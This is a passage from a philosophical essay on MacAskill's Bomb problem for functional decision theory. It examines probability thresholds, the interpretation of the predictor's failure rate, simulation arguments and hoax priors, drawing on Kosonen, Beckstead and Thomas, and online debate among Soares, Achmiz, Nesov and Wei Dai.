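In a comment on cousin_it's post, Scott Garrabrant objected to its assumption that the player can make a fresh random choice at every decision point. Suppose two copies of you face identical situations, and you win only if they choose differently. With independent coin tosses you win half the time, but deterministic copies always choose the same and lose. cousin_it agreed that these are different models and did not know which describes people better. The choice of model does not affect the answer in Bomb, because randomising never helps there. If the simulation and the real agent each tossed a fair coin on seeing a bomb, the real agent would burn to death a quarter of the time.

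Logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that an agent could in principle work out by reasoning, is harder to handle. cousin_it warned that the model has too little detail for a game that uses a "logical coin", whose result is a mathematical fact the player could find by a long calculation. The output of a decision procedure is also a fact of this kind. The tree for Bomb leaves the simulation's choice open and doesn't show how an agent should reason if she can work out what her own procedure will do. Demski accepts that his argument leaves logical uncertainty aside. He thought the concerns about the model made sense but did not consider them damning.

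Another commenter, lackofcheese, wrote that a diagram can show which strategy is best but not whether it is the right diagram. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to decide Bomb by drawing a tree. Suppose a causal decision theorist replaces the simulation with a chance event that puts a bomb in Left with some fixed probability r. "Left if bomb" now loses rD and "Right if bomb" loses r × $100, so Right is better for every r above zero. Demski can object that this tree leaves out the story's explanation of how the bomb got there, since MacAskill stipulated that the prediction almost always matches what the agent does. The causal decision theorist accepts this stipulation but denies that an agent who already sees the bomb should choose as if the prediction were still open.

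## Is this the same as ignoring very small probabilities?

An agent who follows FDT gives the bomb a weight of 10<sup>-24</sup> when she compares policies, which is tiny but not zero. Some philosophers instead propose a probability threshold, a rule under which an agent treats any probability below some cut-off as zero, however much is at stake. The idea is three centuries old and has nothing to do with predictors. In Bomb, a threshold can lead to the same choice as FDT, but the two rules disagree when the loss is large enough, and they face different objections.

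### What thresholds are for

Thresholds are a response to gambles in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff outweighs everything else. A famous example is the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in an early form in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of flips. The game lasts exactly n flips with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected payoff. The number of flips has no limit, so the total is infinite, and an agent who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. Yet half of all players win only $2, and fewer than one in 1,000 win more than $1,024. Bernoulli's solution was to ignore very improbable cases. With a cut-off of one in 10,000, for example, only games of up to 13 flips count, and a ticket is worth about $13.

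Pascal's Mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, has a similar structure. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) discusses a version in which a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he will deliver, paying him is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation. If that is not enough, he can promise more. An agent who ignores probabilities below a high enough threshold keeps her money whatever he promises.

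In a 1777 essay, the French naturalist Buffon tried to work out where the cut-off should be. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated it into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010). Buffon's mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to one that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Since healthy men of that age do not fear dying that day, he concluded that reasonable people should treat any chance below about one in 10,000 as zero. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked the method but pointed out that many of the people who died in the tables were already ill and did worry, so he suggested one in 100,000. According to Kosonen, the mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death of a man of 47 and a man of 37.

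The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), agreed that people disregard such risks but put it down to thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would feel completely at ease if our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose someone to die at once.

Two philosophers have revived the idea. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith holds that an agent may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero but does not have to. Kosonen summarizes his argument as saying that decision-making is a practical activity, so it cannot require infinite precision. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should discount such probabilities. He thinks people can reasonably choose different cut-offs, and sets his own at about one in 2 quadrillion because he is willing to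 neglect the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. His cut-off is about 500 million times larger than the predictor's failure rate in Bomb.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

In the simplest version of the rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent drops every outcome with a probability below the cut-off. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and maximises expected utility as usual.

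The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) describes a game that defeats this version. A random draw picks a whole number from −1 to 19,998, and the player receives that many dollars. She can lose at most $1 and wins $9,998.50 on average, so she should obviously play. But each of the 20,000 results has a probability of one in 20,000, so an agent with Buffon's cut-off has to drop them all. Pruss considers having her drop outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cut-off, but then the theory needs a rule for which ones to drop.

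A version of Bomb has the same problem. Suppose the predictor errs once in 5,000 predictions and D is $14.2 million. An agent with Buffon's cut-off counts the risk of burning and pays $100 to avoid an expected loss of $2,840. Now suppose the bomb has one of three equally likely fuses, and how long she burns depends slightly on which one it has. Each of the three outcomes has a probability of one in 15,000, which is below the cut-off, so she ignores them all and takes Left, even though her total risk of death hasn't changed.

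Defenders reply that the agent should group similar outcomes before she drops any, a suggestion made in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post from the effective altruism community. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if the agent has no preference between them. But this does not help with Pruss's game, where every result has a different value, or with the fuses if she cares about an extra second of burning.

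*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better repair, called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes, except to break ties. With the three fuses, she ignores the worst death because its probability, one in 15,000, is below the cut-off. But the chance of a death at least as bad as the second worst is one in 7,500, which is above the cut-off, so she counts the other two deaths and pays the $100.

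### Risks that add up

Kosonen describes someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible. If each of them ignores that chance, the shot counts as good for everyone, even though it will probably injure somebody.

A threshold can have the same result in Bomb. Suppose the predictor errs once in 20,000 predictions and a million agents each face the problem, again with D at $14.2 million. If they all use Buffon's cut-off to choose a policy, they all choose "Left if bomb", and about 50 of them burn to death. Their losses come to $710 million, while taking Right would have cost the whole group about $100 million. Followers of FDT would each pay the $100, because the other policy has an expected loss of $710 per agent.

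In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection to Smith's view, about agents who make choices over time. Smith and Monton answered that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The post on fanaticism applies this approach to seatbelts. The risk on a single trip may be too small to consider, but a general commitment to wearing a seatbelt reduces a much larger overall risk.

This reply works well for one person's repeated choices but is harder to apply to groups. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. If the operators instead consider their joint chance of success, each one's decision depends on how many others have a similar choice, even if those others are far away and she cannot affect what happens to them.

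### Options that are worse or no better

Suppose one lottery pays $1,000,000 with a probability below the cut-off and another never pays anything. An agent who uses naive discounting is indifferent between them, even though the first might turn out better and cannot turn out worse. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent who excludes a state will not take any bet on it.

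She would also be indifferent between "Right if bomb" and "Left if bomb" if a lottery, rather than a predictor, put a bomb in Left once in a trillion trillion times. In that rare case the first policy would cost her $100 and the second would kill her, but she ignores the case in advance. A follower of FDT counts it, and so chooses to pay the $100 if there is a bomb.

Monton proposes comparing such options directly, so that the better one wins. Another possibility is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Kosonen shows that tie-breaking is not enough, using an artificially high cut-off of 3% to keep the numbers simple:

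| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays more than A in state 2 and the same in every other state. But A has only a 1% chance of paying $100 and B a 2% chance, so the agent ignores the $100 prize in both. After rescaling the remaining probabilities, A is worth about $5.05 and B is worth $5, so there is no tie to break and she chooses A. Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes can create other problems, including circular preferences, according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*.

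Tail discounting avoids these violations of dominance, but Kosonen argues that agents who use it will sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free. Suppose an agent with Buffon's cut-off holds a ticket that pays $1,000 if a horse with a one-in-200 chance wins. If the horse wins, she can swap the $1,000 for a one-in-100 chance of $1 million. She would accept, because that chance is then worth $10,000 to her. Before the race, however, her chance of winning the million is one in 20,000, so she ignores it and thinks the swap would make her ticket worthless. She will therefore pay a small fee to make the swap impossible.

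An agent who simply maximises expected money has no such conflict, because the swap looks good to her both before and after the race. Since there is no predictor and the agent's plans do not affect the horse, she would normally choose the same acts whether she used the prior or the updated odds, but the threshold can make her choices differ. A defender can have the agent stick to her original plan, much as a follower of UDT would, but Kosonen finds that combining this with the threshold has untenable results.

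### Three rules in Bomb

An agent in Bomb might follow any of three rules:

- **Proportional weighting:** She compares policies by the prior odds and multiplies every loss by its probability, as FDT and UDT tell her to.
- **Threshold before looking:** She compares policies by the prior odds but drops every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off.
- **Threshold after looking:** She updates on what she sees, drops any outcome that is still too improbable, and compares acts.

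The table gives the results for Monton's cut-off and two values of D. At 10<sup>30</sup> dollars, D is well above the break-even value of about 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Rule | D = $14.2 million | D = 10<sup>30</sup> dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional weighting | Loses about 10<sup>-17</sup> dollars with Left, $100 with Right: Left | Loses $1 million with Left, $100 with Right: Right |
| Threshold before looking | Loses nothing with Left, $100 with Right: Left | Loses nothing with Left, $100 with Right: Left |
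| Threshold after looking | Loses $14.2 million with Left, $100 with Right: Right | Loses 10<sup>30</sup> dollars with Left, $100 with Right: Right |

If the agent applies a threshold before she looks, she leaves burning to death out of the calculation and takes Left however bad it would be, even if D is infinite. Tail discounting gives the same answer, because a one-in-a-trillion-trillion loss is at the extreme end of the possible outcomes.

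If she applies the threshold after looking, the bomb has a probability of 1, or very nearly 1 if she allows for a trick of the light. The threshold no longer lets her ignore the bomb, so she takes Right. A threshold therefore does not settle whether to take Left or Right. A defender of FDT who relies on one must first show that the agent should apply it to the prior odds, and that is the main point in dispute.

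With D at $14.2 million, proportional weighting and a threshold applied before looking can be hard to tell apart. FDT recommends Left only if the predictor's failure rate is below one in 142,001, which happens to be close to Condorcet's cut-off of one in 144,768. But if burning is ten times as bad, FDT's limit falls to one in 1,420,001, while Condorcet's stays the same.

### Arguments that do not transfer

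The objections to thresholds do not apply to FDT's weighting. Dividing the bomb branch into three fuses makes no difference, because the three expected losses add up to the original one. Small risks to a million agents each add their full expected loss to the total. If one policy is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state with positive probability, it has the higher expected utility, provided that the states' probabilities do not depend on the policy.

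A causal decision theorist can still call Left the worse option in Bomb by treating the contents of the box as the states and denying that they depend on the policy. But that objection has nothing to do with small probabilities, since it would apply equally if the predictor erred 5% of the time and the penalty were a $1,000 fine.

A good defence of thresholds doesn't support FDT either. If Monton is right, an agent should ignore a 10<sup>-24</sup> chance of burning however bad it is, whereas a follower of FDT must compare the expected loss with the price of taking Right. Smith's view may not cover the case. Kosonen reports that Smith thinks the threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and an agent choosing a policy in Bomb faces only a few.

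Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. If the reason is distrust of an estimate, that reason does not help FDT here, because the calculation assumes the predictor's stated failure rate is correct.

### When the stakes are enormous

FDT keeps every outcome in the calculation, so it has the problem that thresholds were meant to solve. Suppose taking Right means fifty years of pain instead of losing $100, and the device in Left would inflict 10<sup>26</sup> years of pain. If the badness of pain is proportional to how long it lasts, "Left if bomb" is as bad in expectation as 100 years of pain, which is worse than fifty. So a follower of FDT chooses the policy that almost guarantees her fifty years of pain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk. If Right meant a thousand years of pain,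 she would still choose that policy if the device would inflict more than 10<sup>27</sup> years. Causal and evidential decision theorists also use expected utility, so they would make the same choice between fifty certain years and such a risk if no predictor were involved.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every solution to this problem is unattractive. In their example, a woman on her deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. She dies that night after making 50,000 trades, which had reduced her chance of any extra life to below one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

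If she should accept every trade, her theory is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, because it requires her to give up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. If she should refuse one of the trades, her theory is timid, because no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas describe similar problems for bad outcomes.

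Expected utility theory is reckless about gains if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and about losses if there is no limit to how bad one can be. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold avoids recklessness in the strict sense but does not stop every bad trade. An agent with Monton's cut-off who values extra years equally would accept about 35,000 of the devil's offers before refusing one. By then she would have traded a certain year of life for a chance of about one in 2 quadrillion of a much longer life.

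A follower of FDT could limit how bad she counts any outcome as being. If nothing could be 10<sup>24</sup> times as bad as paying $100, she would always take Left in Bomb, however terrible the threat. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require limits on utility. But a limit has the drawback that once a situation is bad enough, making it much worse hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on bad outcomes, since further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. Anyone who uses expected utility, not just a follower of FDT, faces the question of whether to accept a limit.

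### "Rounds to never"

In the online argument about Bomb, one defender of FDT wrote that an agent who follows the theory faces the bomb so rarely that it "rounds to never". Taken literally, this means setting a threshold before looking and treating any probability below it as zero. The same writer also said that FDT does better once you multiply the probabilities by the utilities, which is the correct explanation and requires no rounding.

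The writer compared Bomb to a $100 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning $1 million. Buying it is a mistake, even if it happens to be the winning ticket, because a buyer who doesn't know that is paying $100 for an expected prize of 10<sup>-18</sup> dollars. But if the prize were worth 10<sup>30</sup> dollars to her, the ticket would have an expected value of $1 million and she should buy it. If the chance of winning were rounded to zero, the size of the prize would make no difference.

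A defender of FDT should therefore say that burning is so unlikely that, bad as it is, the expected loss is less than $100. This also explains FDT's answer in the version with the $1,000 fine and a 5% failure rate. Taking Left is still the cheaper policy there, even though a 5% chance is too large to treat as zero.

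## Does the story really fix the odds at one in a trillion trillion?

In the case for Left, the bomb has a weight of 10<sup>-24</sup> for an agent who would take Left even on seeing it. MacAskill gives only the predictor's failure rate. To get the weight from that rate, a reader has to decide what the predictor simulated, which agents the rate covers, and whether to believe the story. Each of these choices can change the weight, and some change FDT's answer. Most of the figures below use D = $10 million to keep the arithmetic simple.

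### What does the simulated agent see?

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, noticed that MacAskill leaves this open. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he wrote that if the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, a real bomb must result from an error, and UDT itself recommends taking Right.

On this reading, the chance of a bomb is 10<sup>-24</sup> for every sensible agent, whatever she would do if she saw one. This probability therefore cancels out of the comparison, as it does when a lottery puts the bomb there. The scene is as improbable as MacAskill says, but its improbability is no reason to take Left.

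If the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left instead, her response determines what the predictor does, and FDT and UDT recommend Left as usual.

It might seem natural for the predictor to simulate whatever the agent will in fact see. Another commenter pointed out that this is circular, because what she will see depends on the prediction and the prediction depends on what the simulated agent sees. The predictor could instead look for a prediction that will come true once she has acted on it, but there isn't always exactly one:

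| Agent's policy | Predictor says "Left" and leaves Left empty | Predictor says "Right" and plants a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Prediction comes true | Prediction fails |
| Always Right | Prediction fails | Prediction comes true |
| Left only if it is empty | Prediction comes true | Prediction comes true |
| Left only if it holds a bomb | Prediction fails | Prediction fails |

Most people would follow the policy in the third row. Either prediction about them will come true, so a near-perfect predictor could plant a bomb or leave the box empty. Nate Soares, a co-author of FDT, pointed this out in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a reply to MacAskill by the LessWrong writer Heighn. Soares said he has no incentive to take Left on seeing a bomb if the predictor plants bombs only for agents who would pay for Right even when Left is empty. He would have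 that incentive only if the predictor were "trigger-happy".

Always taking Left can be the better policy even if an agent who takes Left only when it is empty would very rarely find a bomb there. Let q be the chance that she finds one, and D the dollar value of her life. Her policy has an expected loss of q × $100, while always taking Left has an expected loss of 10<sup>-24</sup> × D. A defender of Left in the same discussion valued a life at $1 million and calculated that always taking Left is better if q is above 10<sup>-20</sup>. If D is $10 million, the threshold is 10<sup>-19</sup>. So the prior odds still favor Left unless the reader is almost certain that the simulated agent saw an empty box.

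### What can the note tell her?

A defender of FDT pointed out in 2026 that the timing of the predictor's note is a problem. If the simulated agent reads the note, the predictor must have written it before she knew the simulation's result. If she leaves the same note for the real agent whatever the result, it carries no information about the bomb. If she instead wrote the note after the simulation, it would be informative, but the simulated agent would never have read it, and the real agent might respond to it in a way the predictor had not checked.

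One commenter under MacAskill's essay called the note set-dressing, since the agent could just as well see the bomb through a glass window. She could, but the sight of the bomb raises the same problem. For the simulated agent to see a bomb, the predictor has to show her one before anyone knows whether there will be a real one.

In the discussion of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a commenter imagined an agent who reads the note and does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose the predictor leaves a note with probability n, whatever she has predicted, and the note is truthful with probability t. She is wrong about this agent at least n × t of the time. If her failure rate is 10<sup>-24</sup> or less for every agent, n × t can't exceed that, so she can't always leave a truthful note. And if she almost never leaves a note, the best policy is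 to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note says "Right". That policy almost always saves the agent $100, and it avoids the bomb if a note warns of one.

Schmied's Bomb* removes these problems because the predictor asks only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The predictor can add a note if she shows the simulated agent the same words and leaves the real note only when she plants a bomb. The note is then informative, and both the real and simulated agents have read it.

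In another repair, the predictor first simulates an agent who reads a note saying there is a bomb in Left. If that agent takes Right, the predictor plants the bomb and leaves the note. Otherwise, the predictor runs a second simulation without a note, acts on its result and leaves no note. A follower of FDT would take Left in both simulations, so she finds a note only if the predictor has made an error.

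The defiant agent is not a problem in Bomb*. The predictor correctly foresees that this agent would take Left on seeing a bomb, and leaves the box empty. If she then pays $100 for Right anyway, the prediction is still correct, because it was about what she would do if she saw a bomb, and she didn't see one. Transparent Newcomb avoids the problem in the same way.

### Failure rate among whom?

Even in Bomb*, a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion might be an average over many agents. A predictor who simulates nobody and always predicts "Right" would put a bomb in Left every time. If only one agent in a trillion trillion would take Left on seeing a bomb, she would be wrong at exactly the stated rate. But she would be wrong about every agent who would take Left, so all of those agents would burn.

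A follower of FDT who knew this would take Right. The bomb is there whatever she would do, so "Left if bomb" loses D and "Right if bomb" loses $100. What she needs to know is the failure rate among agents who would take Left, ε<sub>L</sub>. If ε<sub>R</sub> is the failure rate among agents who would take Right, then Left is the better policy when:

ε<sub>L</sub> × D < (1 − ε<sub>R</sub>) × $100

If D is $10 million and ε<sub>R</sub> is small, ε<sub>L</sub> has to be below one in 100,000. The predictor's accuracy about the other agents matters much less. Even if she were wrong about half of them, the limit on ε<sub>L</sub> would only fall to one in 200,000.

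The average failure rate does limit ε<sub>L</sub>. If a fraction f of all agents would take Left, ε<sub>L</sub> can be at most ε / f, which it reaches when every error is about one of those agents. At ε = 10<sup>-24</sup>, this limit is below one in 100,000 if f is above 10<sup>-19</sup>. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If the average covered all of them and just one would take Left, ε<sub>L</sub> would be at most 10<sup>-13</sup> and FDT would still recommend Left. The predictor who always says "Right" can match the stated failure rate only if almost no agents would take Left.

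In the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Said Achmiz, a critic of FDT, took the failure rate to mean that the predictor had made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Soares objected that MacAskill does not say whom the predictor had faced or why the agent believes the predictor is accurate. Another commenter illustrated the objection with two imaginary agents. ObeyBot always does what the predictor says it will do, even if that means burning, so a random number generator would have a perfect record against ObeyBots. SpiteBot always does the opposite, so a predictor who reveals her prediction is always wrong about SpiteBot. To learn anything about a new agent from the track record, we have to assume that the predictor would be equally accurate with other kinds of agent, including the new one.

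A third commenter listed three things that the failure rate might be:

- the measured rate in some sample of past predictions
- a theoretical average over an assumed mix of agents
- an upper limit that holds in every possible scenario

The commenter ruled out the upper limit because nobody could consistently predict a self-harming agent who defies the prediction. The other two give little information about how often the predictor is wrong about a follower of FDT. The commenter concluded that FDT recommends Right in the story as written.

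This criticism of MacAskill's wording is fair, but the wording is easy to fix. An upper limit on the failure rate for every agent is impossible only if the predictor has to predict what the agent will do after learning the prediction. In Bomb*, she only has to know what SpiteBot would do on seeing a bomb, so she can be as accurate about it as about anyone else. We can therefore stipulate without contradiction that the failure rate is 10<sup>-24</sup> for each agent, including those who would take Left. MacAskill needs this stipulation as much as his opponents do, because without it FDT may recommend Right, and then he has no counterexample.

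### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some defenders of FDT deny that an agent who sees the bomb can know that it is real. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, the simulated agent sees everything relevant that the real agent sees, so neither can tell which one she is. MacAskill would then be wrong to say that a follower of FDT takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. If she is the simulation, choosing Left keeps the bomb out of the real box and saves the real agent $100.

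In the post's story, you wake up in one of two identical white rooms after a coin toss you did not see. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. Someone might ask whether you should take it if the coin landed tails, but you can't act on the answer because you don't know how it landed. The post claims that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what the agent should do given that the bomb is real.

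If this is right, it changes the updated odds. Suppose the agent counts every occasion on which the simulated or the real agent sees a bomb, and considers each equally likely to be the one she is experiencing. If she would take Left, the simulated agent certainly sees a bomb, while the real agent sees one with probability 10<sup>-24</sup>. So when she sees a bomb, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation, and the probability that the bomb is real remains tiny. But if she would take Right, both agents almost always see a bomb, and the chance that she is the real one is about one half.

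The argument is therefore unlikely to change anyone's mind. A causal decision theorist who expects to take Right will still take it, even if she cares about the real agent as much as herself. She thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation. If she is, switching to Left would save the real agent $100, but if she is real, switching would kill her. On average, switching would gain $50 and lose about $5 million. Only an agent who already expects to take Left can be nearly sure that the bomb in front of her is simulated.

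Wei Dai had another objection, which applies to agents who care only about themselves. Such an agent can reason that if she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death, so Right is much better. She therefore takes Right however small the chance that she is real, even if it is only 10<sup>-24</sup>.

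Wei Dai argued that UDT can't give this answer because it assigns values to possible histories of the whole world. To express this kind of selfishness, a history would also need a pointer showing which person in it is "me". Without one, the agent has to care about her copies as well as herself. He thought this version of the Bomb argument works against UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values. He saw no problem for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to give them such values.

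A commenter replied that even a selfish person would want, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to taking Left. Wei Dai agreed, but said the person could answer that she had not done so. The commenter accepted that Right would then be rational for her, and suggested that UDT could accommodate this if, after seeing the bomb, she adopted it with values that count only copies who had also seen a bomb without having bound themselves. Wei Dai found nothing wrong with the reasoning, but said this would be a different and perhaps alien kind of selfishness, which the person might be reluctant to adopt.

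We can avoid this issue by changing how the predictor works. In the discussion of the 2025 post, one commenter replaced the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. FDT still recommends Left, because the prediction still depends on how she decides. But she now has no particular reason to suspect that she is a simulation, so she can't take comfort in that possibility.

Stipulating that the simulation is not conscious has much the same effect, since an agent who has experiences must then be the real one. (Some people would reject the stipulation because they think any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious.) The agent still can't plan to take Left if simulated and Right if real, because a faithful simulation would go through the same reasoning, including the step "I am conscious, so I must be real," and make the same choice.

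As another commenter on the 2025 post said, FDT does not require an agent to consider whether she is in a simulation. The calculation by the prior odds uses only the real agent's losses and the chance that the prediction is wrong, and neither depends on whether the simulation has experiences. A defender who relies on the simulation argument has to address difficult questions about consciousness and personal identity to reach an answer that FDT already gives.

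### Is the scene real?

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, also questioned whether the bomb is real, but did not claim that the agent might be a conscious simulation. He thought that the two sides were reading different problems, because most people assume that the situation in a thought experiment is real, while people familiar with UDT think that an agent's policy helps determine which situations occur and so do not make that assumption. Nesov said that for an agent who would take Left, the scene with the bomb is almost entirely "a figment of predictor's imagination".

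He compared the agent to a computer function that takes an observation as input and returns 0 or 1. Even if nobody ever runs the function on the input "green sky", its code determines which number it would return, and someone might be able to prove what that number is without running it. Similarly, an agent can have a definite response to a bomb she will never see, and a predictor can act on that response.

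Achmiz asked what the thought experiment could be about if the scene were not real. He said a function that nobody calls returns nothing. We can ask what someone would do if the sky turned green, but to answer we have to suppose that it has. Heighn argued that there are a trillion trillion possible worlds and that the agent burns in only one. Achmiz replied that once she is looking at the bomb, the others are no longer possible.

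Another commenter tried to find common ground by using the example of TitForTatBot, a program that cooperates in its first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. If the program were shown a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated, the record must be false, since the program would never have played that way. But the program would still have a definite response, which is to cooperate. Achmiz answered that the program would really be in a situation where that history had apparently happened.

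Soares was more combative. He divided Bomb into two cases. In the first, which has a probability of two in a trillion trillion, the predictor is stumped and guesses at random, and everyone should avoid the bomb. In the second, she is accurate, so an agent who sees a bomb and takes it contradicts the story, because she would have left the box empty. Soares said that he could simply deny having seen a bomb, and that he would be wrong only about once in a trillion trillion times.

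To show how he would combine the cases, he described three games, each equally likely, in which a player has to choose an option without knowing which game she is in:

| Option | Lowball | Highball | Extremeball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 | $0 | $5 | $3.33 |
| Middle | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| High | $0 | $5 | $5 | $3.33 |

Middle is the best choice for a player who doesn't know which game she is playing, even though it is not the best option in any of the games. Soares thought taking the bomb was similar. Achmiz replied that the agent in Bomb does know which game she is playing, because she can see the bomb.

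Nesov is right that a person can have a policy for a situation that never arises, just as she can plan an escape route for a fire that never happens. But MacAskill's predictor is fallible, so an agent who would take Left can really face the bomb. The story would contradict itself if the predictor were perfect, because she could then never be in that scene, but with a failure rate of 10<sup>-24</sup> the scene is possible, though very rare, and a real person burns in it. Calling it "almost completely not real" is then a vivid way of giving it a weight of 10<sup>-24</sup>, not a separate reason for doing so.

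### What if the story is false?

The example of TitForTatBot led Achmiz to consider when an agent should doubt what she seems to know. He said that if he ever found himself in Bomb, he would doubt what he had heard about a long-dead predictor before he doubted his own senses. Someone who replied to Wei Dai under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly thought that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be witnessing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error.

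Let h be the prior chance of a hoax, meaning that there is a live bomb in Left whatever the agent would do. The predictor may be a fraud, for instance, or somebody may have built the whole scene to kill her. With probability 1 − h, the story is true. The expected losses are:

- Left if bomb: hD + (1 − h)εD
- Right if bomb: h × $100 + (1 − h)(1 − ε) × $100

Because ε is so small, these are very close to hD and $100. So Right is the better policy once h exceeds about $100/D, which is one in 100,000 when D is $10 million.

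| Prior chance of a hoax (h) | Expected loss from "Left if bomb" | Expected loss from "Right if bomb" | Better policy | Chance of a hoax once an agent who would take Left sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>-17</sup> dollars | $100 | Left | 0 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | 2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> dollars | $100 | Left | about 1/2 |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $100 | Left | about 1 − 10<sup>-18</sup> |
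| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | Right | about 1 − 10<sup>-20</sup> |

The result is strangest when the prior chance of a hoax is one in a million. "Left if bomb" is then clearly the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior odds. Suppose an agent with that policy sees a bomb. Either there is a hoax (a prior chance of one in a million) or a genuine predictor has made an error (one in a trillion trillion), so a hoax is a million trillion times more likely. She should be nearly certain that the bomb would have been there whatever she was disposed to do and that taking Left will kill her, but her policy still requires her to take Left.

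Among a million agents who would take Left, on average one meets a hoax and burns to death, a loss of $10 million. A million agents who would take Right lose $100 million in total. The Left-takers do better overall, but almost all of them who see a bomb are victims of a hoax. Only about one in a million trillion of those who see a bomb does so because a real predictor made a mistake.

This is arguably a harder case for FDT than MacAskill's own. His agent still believes the predictor almost always foresees what people will do. In the hoax case, the agent burns because of a policy designed for a predictor she now thinks almost certainly never existed. Her defenders also can't say this will never happen, because a one-in-a-million risk would regularly kill people in a large population.

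Outside a thought experiment, h would rarely be so low. One commenter on Heighn's post said that no evidence would convince them that a predictor had a 10<sup>-24</sup> chance of being wrong. They would take Right, and would worry that the sadist who devised the scene might have put a bomb there too. Someone who woke up in such a room could easily think the chance of a trick was above one in 100,000, and under FDT she should then pay the $100.

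A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* went further, saying that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. How much uncertainty an agent can accept depends on the stakes. If D is $10 million, she can take Left as long as the chance of a hoax is below one in 100,000. If Left carried a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, she could accept a chance of almost one in ten.

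The bomb could also be a fake, in which case Left is safe. For an agent who updates on what she sees, taking Left is better only if the chance that the bomb is live is below one in 100,000. If hoaxes with live bombs are as common as hoaxes with fake ones, that chance is about one half, and she should take Right.

These doubts about the story are different from what Demski meant when he said that FDT "rejects" improbable problems, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent who disbelieves the story gives some probability to explanations on which the bomb is there whatever she would do, which is a reason to take Right. Demski's reasoning gives a reason to take Left, because an agent who follows it believes every detail of the story, including the predictor's accuracy, and infers that someone who would take Left will hardly ever see a bomb. So a defender of FDT should not answer MacAskill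 by saying that nobody would believe in such a predictor, because the case for Left depends on that belief.

MacAskill can also stipulate that there is no hoax, which a thought experiment allows. If he does so in Bomb*, and also stipulates that the failure rate holds for agents who would take Left, then the prior odds of a bomb for such an agent really are one in a trillion trillion.

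## Does seeing the bomb make the earlier odds irrelevant?

Given those stipulations, both sides agree on the prior odds and agree that the agent will die if she takes Left now. Critics of FDT say that only this certain death matters to her choice, while its defenders say that she should still choose by the prior odds.

### The case against Left

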